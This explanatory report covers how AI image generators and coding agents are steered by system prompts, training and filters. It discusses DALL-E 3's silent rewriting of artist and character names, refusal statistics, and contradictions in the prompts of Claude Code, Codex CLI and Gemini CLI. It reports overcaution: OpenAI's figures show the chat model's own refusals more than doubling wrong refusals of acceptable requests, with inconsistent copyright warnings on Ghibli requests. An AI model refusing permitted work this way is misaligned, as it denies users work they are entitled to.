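The country could account for more of the gap. A language model that associates Saudi Arabia with tradition will tend to mention it, and an image generator with the same association will tend to draw traditional clothes, even if neither affects the other. Gemini showed traditional clothing in 25.7% of its pictures, not far below DALL-E 3's 31.1%. Its API didn't reveal any rewritten text, so it's unclear whether Gemini rewrote the requests, but OpenAI's rewriting can't have caused Gemini's results.

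The word "traditional" probably still had some effect on the clothes, since DALL-E 3 redrew a whole park because of the word "Japanese". One could test this directly by giving DALL-E 3 the same rewritten texts with and without "traditional" and comparing the clothes.

Alsudais also found that the API's rewrites often specified gender and ethnicity, with words such as "Caucasian", "Hispanic" and "Black". The most common added word was "diverse", although the late-2023 rule had banned it. The pictures date from 2025, more than a year after OpenAI had removed the diversity rule from ChatGPT, so the API evidently had either other instructions or a model that had learned in training to add such words.

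### An experiment on hidden instructions

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, ran the kind of test that the study of nationalities lacks. They used open image generators, including Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, whose instructions anyone can read and change. In these generators, a language model converts the user's request, together with a default system prompt, into numbers that guide the picture, so nobody has to see a rewritten request.

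The researchers gave these language models requests that named only an occupation, such as "a botanist", with and without the default system prompt. Without it, the numbers had weaker associations with gender, and when the models turned the numbers back into words, far fewer of the words referred to gender. Since the model and the request stayed the same, the system prompt must have caused the difference, even though its purpose was to help the model interpret requests.

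The link to the finished pictures is less direct. The words and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Removing the instructions changed the overall variety of Qwen-Image's pictures only slightly, and that of SANA's somewhat more.

Park and colleagues then replaced the default instructions with new ones that the language model writes for each request. The model first looks for stereotypes the request might trigger, then encourages variety only in what the user left open. For "a male art teacher", the teacher stays male but his age and ethnicity can vary. This reduced the skew and increased variety more than removing the default instructions had, and the pictures matched the requests almost as well. The method resembles OpenAI's idea from 2023, except that the instructions depend on the request instead of applying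 one set of proportions to everybody. However, the researchers measured skew as the distance from equal shares, so their test assumes the first of Conitzer and Leben's four targets.

### OpenAI's demographic figures since 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the generator with DALL-E 3 on requests that gave few details, such as "a doctor" or "three construction workers".

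| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Black people, in pictures of one person | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people, in pictures of one person | 7% | 2% |
| Single-person requests where gender varied over 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
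| Single-person requests where race varied over 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |

The newer model showed a wider range of people overall, but East Asian people became rarer, and neither model produced anyone in OpenAI's category for very dark skin. The results for gender were the weakest, with GPT-4o drawing the same gender 20 times in a row for more than half of the single-person requests.

DALL-E 3's share of men seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2023 finding that the model's pictures were mostly of women. The most likely explanation is that the requests were different. The earlier finding included whatever the first testers asked for, while the later test used fixed descriptions, including some occupations that the model may associate with men.

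OpenAI's figures seem to compare GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 after the company had removed the diversity rule, so they don't show what the rule had achieved. OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 as a tool that ChatGPT called, and by 2025 the rule had probably been gone for over a year. If ChatGPT had still been choosing descents with equal probability, white people could hardly have made up 90% of the single-person pictures. GPT-4o's progress may therefore look larger than it would have against the version from December 2023.

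OpenAI also checked for the opposite mistake, using requests such as "the founding fathers" where the right answer doesn't vary. DALL-E 3's pictures matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o's 97%. GPT-4o's pictures were also more varied when the request was open, which suggests that a better model doesn't have to give up accuracy for variety. But OpenAI ran these tests itself on examples it chose, and GPT-4o might not do as well on the hundreds of less famous events in DoFaiR.

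OpenAI said it would make further improvements by training on more varied examples, and that it eventually wanted its defaults to reflect each user's location. It also said that its data didn't imply a single correct balance of gender or race.

Its 2026 system cards don't show whether the newer models got any closer. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, give detailed results on blocking sexual, violent and hateful pictures, but no figures on the gender, race or skin tone of the people the models draw. OpenAI may have run tests of this without publishing them, but the GPT-4o figures from March 2025 are the closest guide in the system cards discussed here to what today's ChatGPT draws when asked for a doctor.

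## Artists' styles, characters and real people in ChatGPT's image rules

OpenAI's instructions for DALL-E 3 also covered requests that named a painter whose style the user wanted, a cartoon character, or a real person such as a president or a neighbour. In most of these cases, OpenAI told ChatGPT to replace the name with a description and draw the picture anyway. In public, OpenAI talked more about refusals than about these replacements, which are easier for users to miss.

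### The cut-off for artists

In the extracted prompt that Willison (2023) quoted on 7 October 2023, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to name an artist only if their last work was over 100 years old. Van Gogh and Klimt were given as examples of artists ChatGPT could name, and Picasso and Kahlo as examples of artists it couldn't. Near the end of the same prompt, which The Decoder published in full, OpenAI told ChatGPT to replace the name of any creative professional or studio. That instruction had no such exception for old work, so taken literally it ruled out Van Gogh too.

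A month later OpenAI had merged the two rules and set a fixed cutoff year. The copy that leolty, in *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, dates to 7 November 2023 bans the styles of artists, creative professionals and studios "whose latest work was created after 1912". Goya had replaced Klimt in the examples, because Klimt painted until his death in 1918, which the earlier cutoff allowed but the new one did not. Conitzer and Leben quote the rule from February 2024, and it is still there in a copy from October 2024 that Willison posted on GitHub as simonw (2024).

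It isn't clear why OpenAI chose 1912. Works published before 1928 were in the public domain in the United States in 2023, so OpenAI may have picked an earlier year to be safe. But copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so no cutoff year for imitating styles would have matched a legal boundary.

### A picture in the style of Frida Kahlo

When a user named an artist on the wrong side of the line, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives for the style, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. Suppose a user asked for "my sister holding her cat, in the style of Frida Kahlo". ChatGPT might have chosen these substitutes:

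| Step | What replaces "Frida Kahlo" |
|---|---|
| Three adjectives | Vivid, symbolic, dreamlike |
| Movement or era | Mexican modernism of the 1930s |
| Medium | Oil paint |

DALL-E 3 would then have received a caption that began "A vivid, symbolic, dreamlike oil painting in the spirit of 1930s Mexican modernism". This preserves much of Kahlo's style, because few famous painters fit the description and an image generator trained on captioned pictures could easily produce something close to her work. By 2024 OpenAI also wanted captions of around 100 words, long enough to include flowers in the sister's hair and large leaves behind her. A caption would probably have preserved less of the style of a painter who belonged to no obvious movement.

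The DALL-E 3 system card illustrates OpenAI's artist policy with two captions and the pictures they produced. One caption asks for "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors", and the other is the same without "Picasso-inspired". The second caption leaves out two of the three substitutes. Had ChatGPT followed the full procedure, it would presumably have added Cubism, which Picasso founded with Georges Braque, and oil paint. The result could therefore have been closer to Picasso's style than OpenAI's example.

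### What OpenAI announced and what users saw

OpenAI says that it added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, and that it would maintain a blocklist of living artists' names. But both examples of forbidden artists in the extracted prompt were long dead (Kahlo died in 1954 and Picasso in 1973), and the prompt called for a substitution rather than a refusal.

Both accounts may be accurate. A filter could have caught the names of living artists while the prompt dealt with everybody else. Even so, someone who read only the system card would have expected ChatGPT to use Kahlo's name freely. Going by the written rules, a user should have seen the following:

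| Artist in the request | What the user should have seen |
|---|---|
| Van Gogh | A picture from a caption that could include his name |
| Kahlo, October 2023 | "I can't reference this artist", with no reason, then pictures in a described style |
| Kahlo, from November 2023 | A picture in a described style, with no set notice |
| A living artist | A refusal, according to the system card |

The November change made the substitution harder to notice, because OpenAI dropped the set sentence about the artist but kept the ban on showing captions in the chat. A user who didn't click on the picture to read its caption could have believed the picture was DALL-E 3's best attempt at Kahlo's style.

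ChatGPT's actual replies were less consistent than the table suggests. Craner (2023) reports that ChatGPT agreed to make a picture in the style of Jean-Michel Basquiat, who died in 1988, but then hit an error. When Craner asked again, it declined because Basquiat "was active within the last 100 years". ChatGPT first failed to apply the rule, then cited a policy that OpenAI had told it not to mention. It had apparently been inconsistent about Matisse too, since Craner adds that Matisse was still working in 1953. To apply the rule, the model had to recall when each artist stopped working and check that date against the 100-year limit.

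Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta* shows how ChatGPT behaved under the later version. It produced an armoured superhero "inspired by general comic book themes", a description that doesn't sound much like either artist's work. Only when the user asked about its policy did ChatGPT explain the 1912 cutoff and name the examples in the prompt. OpenAI had published nothing as candid on the subject.

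### Copyrighted characters

The November 2023 prompt also had a rule about copyrighted characters, which the October copy lacked. ChatGPT was not allowed to name such a character or describe one indirectly. It had to describe a specific different character instead, with another colour, hairstyle or defining feature, and it was not to discuss copyright policies in its responses.

Anthropic later gave Claude nearly the opposite rule, which treats a recoloured character as still protected and has Claude tell the user why it won't draw the character. Under OpenAI's rule, a parent who asked for Sonic might have received a green hedgehog with no explanation and naturally assumed that DALL-E 3 didn't know what Sonic looked like.

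DALL-E 3 could depict many characters. Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* (2023), published four days before the date on leolty's copy, says the software could make a faux photograph of Spider-Man eating pizza. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that pictures based on popular culture can include other people's characters or designs. The company says it transforms some requests and refuses others, but can't anticipate every case. It advises extra scrutiny before anyone uses the pictures commercially.

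Conitzer and Leben think these rules were meant to keep OpenAI out of legal trouble. They cite the copyright lawyer Rebecca Tushnet, who has argued that companies may train on protected material as long as they don't reproduce it in the output. Her argument fits the character rule well, but it fits the artist rule less well because a new picture in an existing style usually doesn't reproduce any protected material. OpenAI's own explanation for the artist rule is that imitation had raised concerns "within the creative community".

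### Real people

In October and November 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT two conflicting instructions on public figures. Under the first, ChatGPT was not to draw them and had to suggest other ideas. Under the second, it had to replace any real person's name with a generic description that kept only gender and physique, even if the user had asked for no changes. It also had to catch misspellings such as "Barake Obema" and avoid identifying titles, so a president became a "politician" and the Pope a "religious figure". A name could stay if it would only appear as written text in the picture.

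By February 2024 the instruction to decline had gone.

| | October and November 2023 | February to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Decline and suggest something else, or replace the name | Draw someone of similar gender and physique who doesn't look like them |
| Private individuals | Replace the name, even if ChatGPT doesn't know the person | Ask the user what the person looks like |

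The later rule on private individuals, such as a user's neighbour, told ChatGPT to ask the user for a description. OpenAI's stated reason was that ChatGPT doesn't know what these people look like. The rule did little to protect their privacy, because the user could supply the description.

According to OpenAI, the early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures even when the caption didn't name them. OpenAI gives three examples of rewritten prompts from its tests. Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele in Hawaii became "a political leader", LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player", and Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became a respected elderly black politician in the same suit. Even the phrase "a famous pop-star" could lead the model to draw a real person. The Mandela rewrite also kept the Black Panther, a Marvel character whose name the November rule would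 have removed.

OpenAI therefore added more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that looked for public figures in finished pictures. It tested the result in two ways:

1. GPT-4 wrote 500 requests for pictures of public figures. A classifier found the faces in the pictures, GPT-4 identified them, and people reviewed the labels. With the early version, 2.5% of the pictures showed a public figure. With the added safeguards, none did.
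2. OpenAI took 500 requests from its first testers that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the new classifier, refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% or so led to pictures without a public figure.

With no failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, so the two tests may not disagree. The second test is more useful because it separates ChatGPT's filtering from the image component's. ChatGPT forwarded roughly 331 of the 500 requests, and the image component stopped about 145 of those, or 44%. OpenAI clearly didn't rely on ChatGPT following its instructions. The figures can't show how much of ChatGPT's filtering came from the prompt and how much from training, or how many harmless pictures the classifier blocked.

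### GPT-4o and the Studio Ghibli pictures

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o itself. ChatGPT still called the generator as a tool, but the new one could also transform photographs that users uploaded. Several rules on people and styles changed at the same time.

OpenAI went from forbidding pictures of public figures to permitting them. In its report on the new generator, it says that adults who don't want ChatGPT to draw them can opt out, and that it still tries to block sexual, violent and hateful pictures, among others. It cites educational, satirical and political uses as the benefit. Willison (2025) called the policy much more permissive than DALL-E's and wondered whether there would be a rush to opt out. In its launch text, quoted in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, OpenAI promised "heightened restrictions" whenever a picture of a real person was involved.

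OpenAI introduced GPT-4o image generation gradually, so for a short time the answer to a request could depend on whether the user had GPT-4o or DALL-E. Willison noted that ChatGPT at first did not show which of the two had made a picture. OpenAI then added a label to pictures made by DALL-E.

OpenAI repeated its 2023 sentence about artists almost word for word, saying it had added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. This time it didn't mention a blocklist. It described the refusal as a "conservative approach" that it was taking while it learned how artists and others used the tool.

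Within a day or two, users were turning photographs and memes into scenes that looked like films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a man in Germany who did this with a photo of his cat and thought of hanging the result on the wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

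The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it continued to block the styles of "individual living artists" but allowed "broader studio styles". Studio Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, was 84 and still living, so the block covered him. According to Tech Trends Global (2025), which reposted a Mashable report, ChatGPT refused to redraw an uploaded picture in his style. A user could get much the same look by naming the studio instead.

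OpenAI's policy on living artists was old, but its policy on studios was new, though its statement makes both sound old. The extracted rule had barred any studio whose latest work came after 1912. Ghibli dates from 1985, so until at least October 2024 ChatGPT should have replaced the name with a description. The change may also have allowed Kahlo's style, since the 2025 statement covers only living artists.

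ChatGPT didn't apply the new line consistently. When The Decoder tested Ghibli requests, some produced a picture and others a copyright warning. The Decoder suspects the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour, not a deliberate restriction. OpenAI's test results across all of its safety policies make this more plausible. They compare the filters alone with the filters plus the chat model's own refusals.

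| Test requests | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to break the rules | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the hard requests, the chat model's refusals prevented a few unsafe pictures but more than doubled the number of wrong refusals. A Ghibli request is close to the kinds of request that the model had learned to treat with caution, though it isn't an attack. Prompt text could also have contributed. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy from August 2025, has a general instruction not to reproduce "song lyrics or any other copyrighted material". If a similar instruction was in force in March, a model could have applied it to Ghibli requests.

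### Artists' objections and OpenAI's reasons

The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its products. She said, "It's an insult. It's exploitation." Many people also shared a 2016 clip in which Miyazaki calls an AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a demonstration of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, not to images in Ghibli's style, but he also said then that he would never want to use the technology in his own work.

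The illustrators in Bloomberg Law's 2023 article had a more practical fear, that a program imitating their work would replace them. A rule about names only partly addresses this, because a client can describe the style instead of naming the illustrator, and the illustrator still loses the commission.

The law offers artists limited help. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer whom O'Brien and Parvini interviewed, says that the law doesn't protect style as such, but that someone could freeze a frame of a Ghibli film and find specific elements that reappear in generated pictures. A commentator in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* considers the fair use question "very much open", because marketing good imitations of a particular author could count against a company in court. A licence from Ghibli would matter here, but OpenAI didn't answer when reporters asked whether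 it had one.

OpenAI's stated reason for the looser rules is creative freedom. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Jang also argued that some old refusals were themselves insulting because, for example, blocking a request to make someone's eyes look more Asian implied that the change would be offensive. The Decoder says competition was probably another motive, since xAI's Grok placed almost no limits on images, and notes that Jang didn't comment on copyright.

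The argument about freedom is a good one for satire and for the cat on the wall, but it doesn't justify treating a person's style differently from a studio's. Most people who ask for Miyazaki's style think of it as the studio's style, and it may be unclear how the rule applies to a lone illustrator with a company name. OpenAI may have chosen this distinction because it is easy to state and protects individuals who ask for little more than to have their names left out.

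### From prompt text to training and filters

OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-4o generator several times. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) announced GPT Image 1.5 in December. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed on 21 April 2026 with a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that only paying subscribers could use this mode at launch. Images 2.5 arrived on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people were then making more than 3 billion images a week with its tools.

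Thinking mode revives the idea of changing a request instead of refusing it, but OpenAI now trains the model to do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of both modes on requests designed to break the company's rules. The ordinary mode produced a violating picture 22.0% of the time and thinking mode 6.7%, a difference OpenAI credits to training the model to turn bad requests into safe ones. After filtering, the rates were about 0.9% and 0.8% of attempts, so the training mostly reduced the number of violating pictures the filters had to catch.

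OpenAI reports that 1.1% of such requests to the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, and 1.4% to the faster one, produced an unsafe picture that passed every check. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.6%, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

OpenAI's reports and the extracted prompts together give a rough idea of where the safeguards are:

| | Prompt text | Training | Filters |
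|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, 2023 | Rules on artists, characters and real people | ChatGPT's general habit of refusing | Blocklists, and classifiers for requests and pictures |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | None described | The chat model's refusals | Classifiers for requests, and a reasoning model that checks pictures |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | None described | Thinking mode's safe rewrites | Classifiers for requests, and a reasoning model that checks inputs and pictures |
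| Images 2.5, September 2026 | "Safety prompts" for checking requests | No new training of the image model described | Checks by a language model, and a reasoning model for inputs and pictures |

"None described" means only that OpenAI doesn't discuss the system prompt as a safeguard, since ChatGPT has one in every one of these years. The April report describes text classifiers that screen requests, while the September report on Images 2.5 describes "special-purpose safety prompts" and checks by a language model. Written instructions seem to have returned, this time for a model that only decides whether to let a request through. OpenAI hasn't published these instructions in the report.

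The refusal to generate images in a living artist's style doesn't fit anywhere in the table after 2023, because OpenAI never says whether it comes from a prompt, the model's training or a filter. The two reports from 2026 don't mention artists' styles, copyrighted characters or the opt-out for public figures. They also have no separate test for pictures of real people, and they put "fabricated or compromising depictions" of them in the same category as religious satire and attempts to get around the rules.

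The refusal may still be in force, since OpenAI describes each set of safeguards as building on the last. Meanwhile, the generators have become better at imitating styles, which the refusal restricts. OpenAI said that Images 2.0 would reflect many styles more faithfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026), and it made a similar promise for Images 2.5.

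## Coding agents: what their instructions say and where they conflict

Instructions for coding agents cover things that rarely come up in a chat, such as when to save a change to a project's history. They are also easier for outsiders to read, because OpenAI and Google publish the code of their command-line agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and anyone who installs Claude Code receives its prompt text with the program. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) compared the prompts of all three as they stood in early 2026.

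| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1,490 | 298 | 245 |
| Characters | 78,000 | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| Source of the text | The installed program | A file in the open-source code | Assembled from the open-source code, with every optional section on |

The line counts exaggerate the differences. Mason's copy of the Claude Code prompt includes definitions for more than 15 tools, while the Codex CLI copy is a single text file that probably omits most of its tool definitions. Gemini CLI's prompt has the fewest lines but more text than Codex CLI's.

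### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer who runs a web shop tells a coding agent, "Customers can use the same discount code twice. Please fix it." The main instructions for each step of the fix are below, taken from versions released between 2025 and early 2026 unless a later date is given.

1. Reading before editing. An agent that edits a file from memory can overwrite something the programmer changed a minute ago. Anthropic told Claude Code to read first in three places: the general instructions and the definitions of two tools, Edit and Write. The code editor Cursor had a more precise rule, quoted in nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts*: reread a file before patching it unless you opened it within your last five messages.
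2. Choosing a tool. Claude Code can search the project with its own search tool or with standard commands such as `grep`, which it runs through a tool called Bash. Anthropic prefers the search tool. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) shows that it softened this from "MUST avoid" the standard commands to avoiding them unless the user asks or the task truly needs them. OpenAI told Codex to use `apply_patch`, its editing tool, for changes to a single file, but not for jobs like replacing a word throughout a project, according to a copy of the prompt on git.halfakop.ru.
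3. Planning. Anthropic told Claude Code to use TodoWrite, a tool that shows the user a checklist, "VERY frequently". OpenAI gave Codex three examples of good plans and three of bad ones, and allowed only one step to be in progress at a time.
4. Making the change. Anthropic's prompt notes that a bug fix doesn't require cleaning up the code around it. OpenAI wanted "surgical precision" in existing projects. Google told Gemini CLI to include follow-up work that the request directly implies, which here might mean a new error message for customers.
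5. Testing. Google told Gemini CLI always to look for related tests and update them. OpenAI told Codex not to add tests to a project that has none. Anthropic used to tell Claude Code to verify its work with tests where possible, but removed that line in version 2.0.
6. Asking or proceeding. The request doesn't say whether a customer can reuse a code after a refund. Claude Code has a tool for putting such questions to the user. OpenAI told Codex to resolve problems by itself and keep going until the task was done.
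7. Committing, which means saving the change to the project's history. Anthropic told Claude Code never to commit unless the user asked. In August 2026 it made an exception for sessions that run in the background, which now commit their work and push it to a server so that it isn't lost. This is in the changelog that Anthropic (2026) publishes.
8. Reporting. Claude Code was to answer in fewer than four lines, Gemini CLI in fewer than three. For a tiny change, Codex could write two to five sentences or three bullet points.

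Given the same request, one agent might change only one line, while another also adds a test and an error message. The programmer could easily attribute the difference to the models.

Since 11 August 2026, newer Claude models can use the Write tool to overwrite a file they haven't read in that session, while older models still have to read it first.

### Ask first or keep going

The three companies described their agents differently from the first line.

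| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An interactive agent that helps users | A coding assistant in the terminal | An interactive agent specialising in software engineering |
| Autonomy | Ask when something is unclear, and don't surprise the user | Persist until the task is finished | Persist, but in interactive mode confirm before going beyond the request |
| Editing | Change only what the task needs | Be ambitious in a new project and precise in an old one | Follow the project's conventions and do implied follow-up work |
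| Brevity | Usually under four lines | Depends on the size of the change | Under three lines |

nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* concludes that Codex CLI prioritizes finishing tasks, while Claude Code prioritizes the user's consent. The instructions it quotes support this. Anthropic told Claude Code that pausing to confirm does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a lot, and that a user who approves an action once hasn't approved it in every context. OpenAI told Codex that it was bad to describe a solution in a message instead of implementing it.

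*The DNA of Coding Agents*, a comparison from April 2026, also gives weight to the identity lines, arguing that an agent described as an engineer will push back on bad ideas more than one described as a helper. That is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. Its evidence on Gemini CLI is a little better because it quotes a developer, Daniela Petruzalek, who said the rule on implied follow-up work caused "80% of my problems" with the agent.

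The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic has since narrowed. In the prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added that the agent and the user "collaborate". Its guidance for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, warns developers that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI advises letting the model make reasonable assumptions. Codex's old instruction to persist had encouraged similar behavior.

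### Most of the text is in the tool definitions

When Claude Code 2.0 came out in September 2025, its main prompt had 169 lines and its tool definitions had 851, or 83% of the total. Anthropic used the definitions for rules about behaviour as well as technical details. The Bash definition, for example, explained which commands to run in parallel and which to run one after another.

Someone who reads only the main prompt can therefore miss most of the instructions, and can also think that text was deleted when it was only moved. Between two versions of Claude Code in early 2026, tool definitions fell from 35% to 13% of the prompt text. Mason found that Anthropic had moved many of them into a separate field of the request, so the model still received them.

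Claude Code also has no single fixed prompt. Piebald's *claude code system prompts* (2026) lists more than 110 pieces of text in the April version, many of which Claude Code includes only under certain conditions. Mason recorded 49 sessions and found that only details such as the date and the current folder varied within a version, but a user with different settings could get different pieces.

This makes total sizes hard to compare. *The DNA of Coding Agents* reports a measured total of about 8,500 tokens for everything Codex CLI sends with a trivial first message, of which the `apply_patch` instructions take roughly 800. It estimates 10,000 to 13,000 tokens for Gemini CLI and 6,000 to 10,000 for Claude Code. The Claude Code estimate is hard to reconcile with Mason's copy, which has 78,000 characters of English, or nearly 20,000 tokens.

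### Rules that correct a habit

OpenAI told Codex to edit files with `apply_patch` and never to try `applypatch` or `apply-patch`. The warning is odd because the correct name is in the tool's definition, and models rarely have trouble copying a name. nilenso suspects that OpenAI trained the model in a harness where the tool had one of the other names, and that the model kept the habit of using it after the name changed.

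That is conjecture, as nilenso says of all its explanations for such rules. Cursor, which also runs OpenAI's models, had to tell them that the terminal has no program called ApplyPatch. The habit therefore probably comes from the models rather than Codex's prompt, but this doesn't show how they acquired it. Programmers often put hyphens in command names, as in `apt-get`, so a model could also have derived `apply-patch` from ordinary text.

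A change to Codex's code titled *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)* includes a nearby correction whose history is clearer. One version of the instruction shows the model how to send a patch wrapped in JSON, a structured data format, while the other tells it not to use JSON. OpenAI evidently used both formats at some point, and a model that usually produced one would need an instruction to use the other.

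Some corrections appear in nearly every agent's prompt. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor all discourage unnecessary comments in code, and that several prompts press the model to make tool calls in parallel. Breunig attributes the first correction to the many chatty comments in public code, and the second to training examples that mostly show one call at a time. The first explanation is easy to believe for anyone who has read much public code, but the second is a guess about data the companies don't publish.

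Users mostly notice these rules when the model breaks them. If the model misspells a tool's name, the harness normally returns an error and the model tries again, so the programmer sees a failed step and a short delay. The failure was more visible when Claude Code famously kept using phrases like "You're absolutely right" despite Anthropic's instruction to avoid them.

### Mason's search for contradictions

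Mason looked for conflicts in two ways. The first was a directed search of the Claude Code prompt, divided into 56 blocks. Each block got labels for its topics and for whether it was an order, a ban, advice or information. Comparing every pair of blocks under five rules would have taken about 15,680 checks, but most pairs had no topic in common or couldn't conflict, which left 100 to 200. Simple code checked for problems such as word-for-word repetition, and a language model judged the rest.

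| Type of problem | Found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use TodoWrite, but never while committing |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule on reading first, in the general instructions and again in tool definitions |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Make calls in parallel, but follow the commit steps in order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bans editing files through Bash |

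Mason rated 14 of the 21 as minor. Most of the overlaps are consistent repetitions, which become a problem only if someone at Anthropic edits one copy and forgets the others.

The four direct contradictions all concern one tool, TodoWrite. Anthropic told Claude Code in two places to use it all the time, but banned it in the procedures for commits and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. Each of the two orders conflicts with each of the two bans, which makes four contradictions. Mason rated all four "critical", which seems too severe. A person would probably read the bans as exceptions to a general rule, and a model may well do the same. If it doesn't, the usual result is an unnecessary tool call and an extra line in a checklist.

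Anthropic has since removed the conflict for most users of its newer models. On 14 August 2026 it withdrew TodoWrite and the related task tools from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and later models, though users can restore them with a setting. *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that Claude Code now explains its plan in prose instead of showing a checklist. In the article's one measured example, the same task took five turns instead of seven and cost about 20% less.

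For the second search, Mason gave all three prompts to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' notes and looked for something new. The search produced 116 findings for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 21 for Gemini CLI, and cost $0.27 in total.

Mason calls the Codex CLI prompt the cleanest of the three. It is short, which leaves less room for conflict, but it also got much less scrutiny than the Claude Code prompt. Ten models read the Claude Code prompt, and the search continued until three in a row advised against another reading. The other two searches ended the first time a model gave that advice, after two models for Codex CLI and three for Gemini CLI. Stopping the Claude Code search at the same point would have missed the last two models' 22 findings.

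#### Two problems in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI has a tool called `save_memory` for lasting preferences, such as always indenting code with tabs. When a conversation becomes too long, a model follows separate instructions from Google to condense the history into a summary with fixed fields. This summary becomes the agent's only memory of what happened. It has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concludes that they are guaranteed to disappear. An agent that had been indenting with tabs would then switch to spaces without explanation.

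The lack of a field for preferences is a real gap, but Mason has not shown that it guarantees they will be lost. Mason did not run a long session to test this. The model could write a preference into another field, or the program could keep a copy outside the conversation and add it back. Mason also treats a bug that Google fixed in January 2026 as independent confirmation, but that bug was a different fault that made the condensing step repeat endlessly, and the fix did not add the missing field.

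Google also told Gemini CLI to explain every tool call in one sentence before making it, to write fewer than three lines and not to narrate its tool use mechanically. Fixing the discount bug might take six calls, and six sentences won't normally fit in two lines. Mason considers it impossible to obey all three instructions in any task with several calls. But the limit may apply to each message between calls, in which case one sentence fits easily and only the ban on narration still conflicts with the explanations. To satisfy both, each explanation would have to give a reason for the call, such as "The bug is probably in the checkout code".

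#### The limits of the study

One person labelled the blocks and the 21 conflicts, and only for Claude Code. In the second search, language models rated the severity of their own findings, including the 12 they called "alarming" in Claude Code. Mason also switched on every optional section of the Gemini CLI prompt, so some of its conflicts may never occur in a real session. The main limitation is that Mason analysed only text, so the study can show that two instructions are hard to reconcile, but not how often an agent goes wrong because of them.

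### How a model settles a contradiction

Ordinary software often stops with an error when two of its settings are incompatible, but a language model has no separate step for checking its instructions against each other. It continues the text it is given, and both TodoWrite rules affect what it is likely to write next. During a commit, the model may follow the ban because it mentions that specific task. After a long session full of checklist updates, another update may be more likely. In both cases the harness receives a valid request and runs it.

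The user sees a checklist that may or may not include a line for the commit. Neither version looks like an error, and the next session may produce the other one.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested which instructions nine models follow when rules in different parts of the prompt conflict. Overall, the models followed the system prompt, project files and the user's instructions over the descriptions of tools and skills. How early or late a rule came in the prompt didn't explain this ranking. This was a pilot with only four conflicts, but it suggests that models are less likely to follow a conflicting rule if it is in a tool definition, where Anthropic put most of Claude Code's text.

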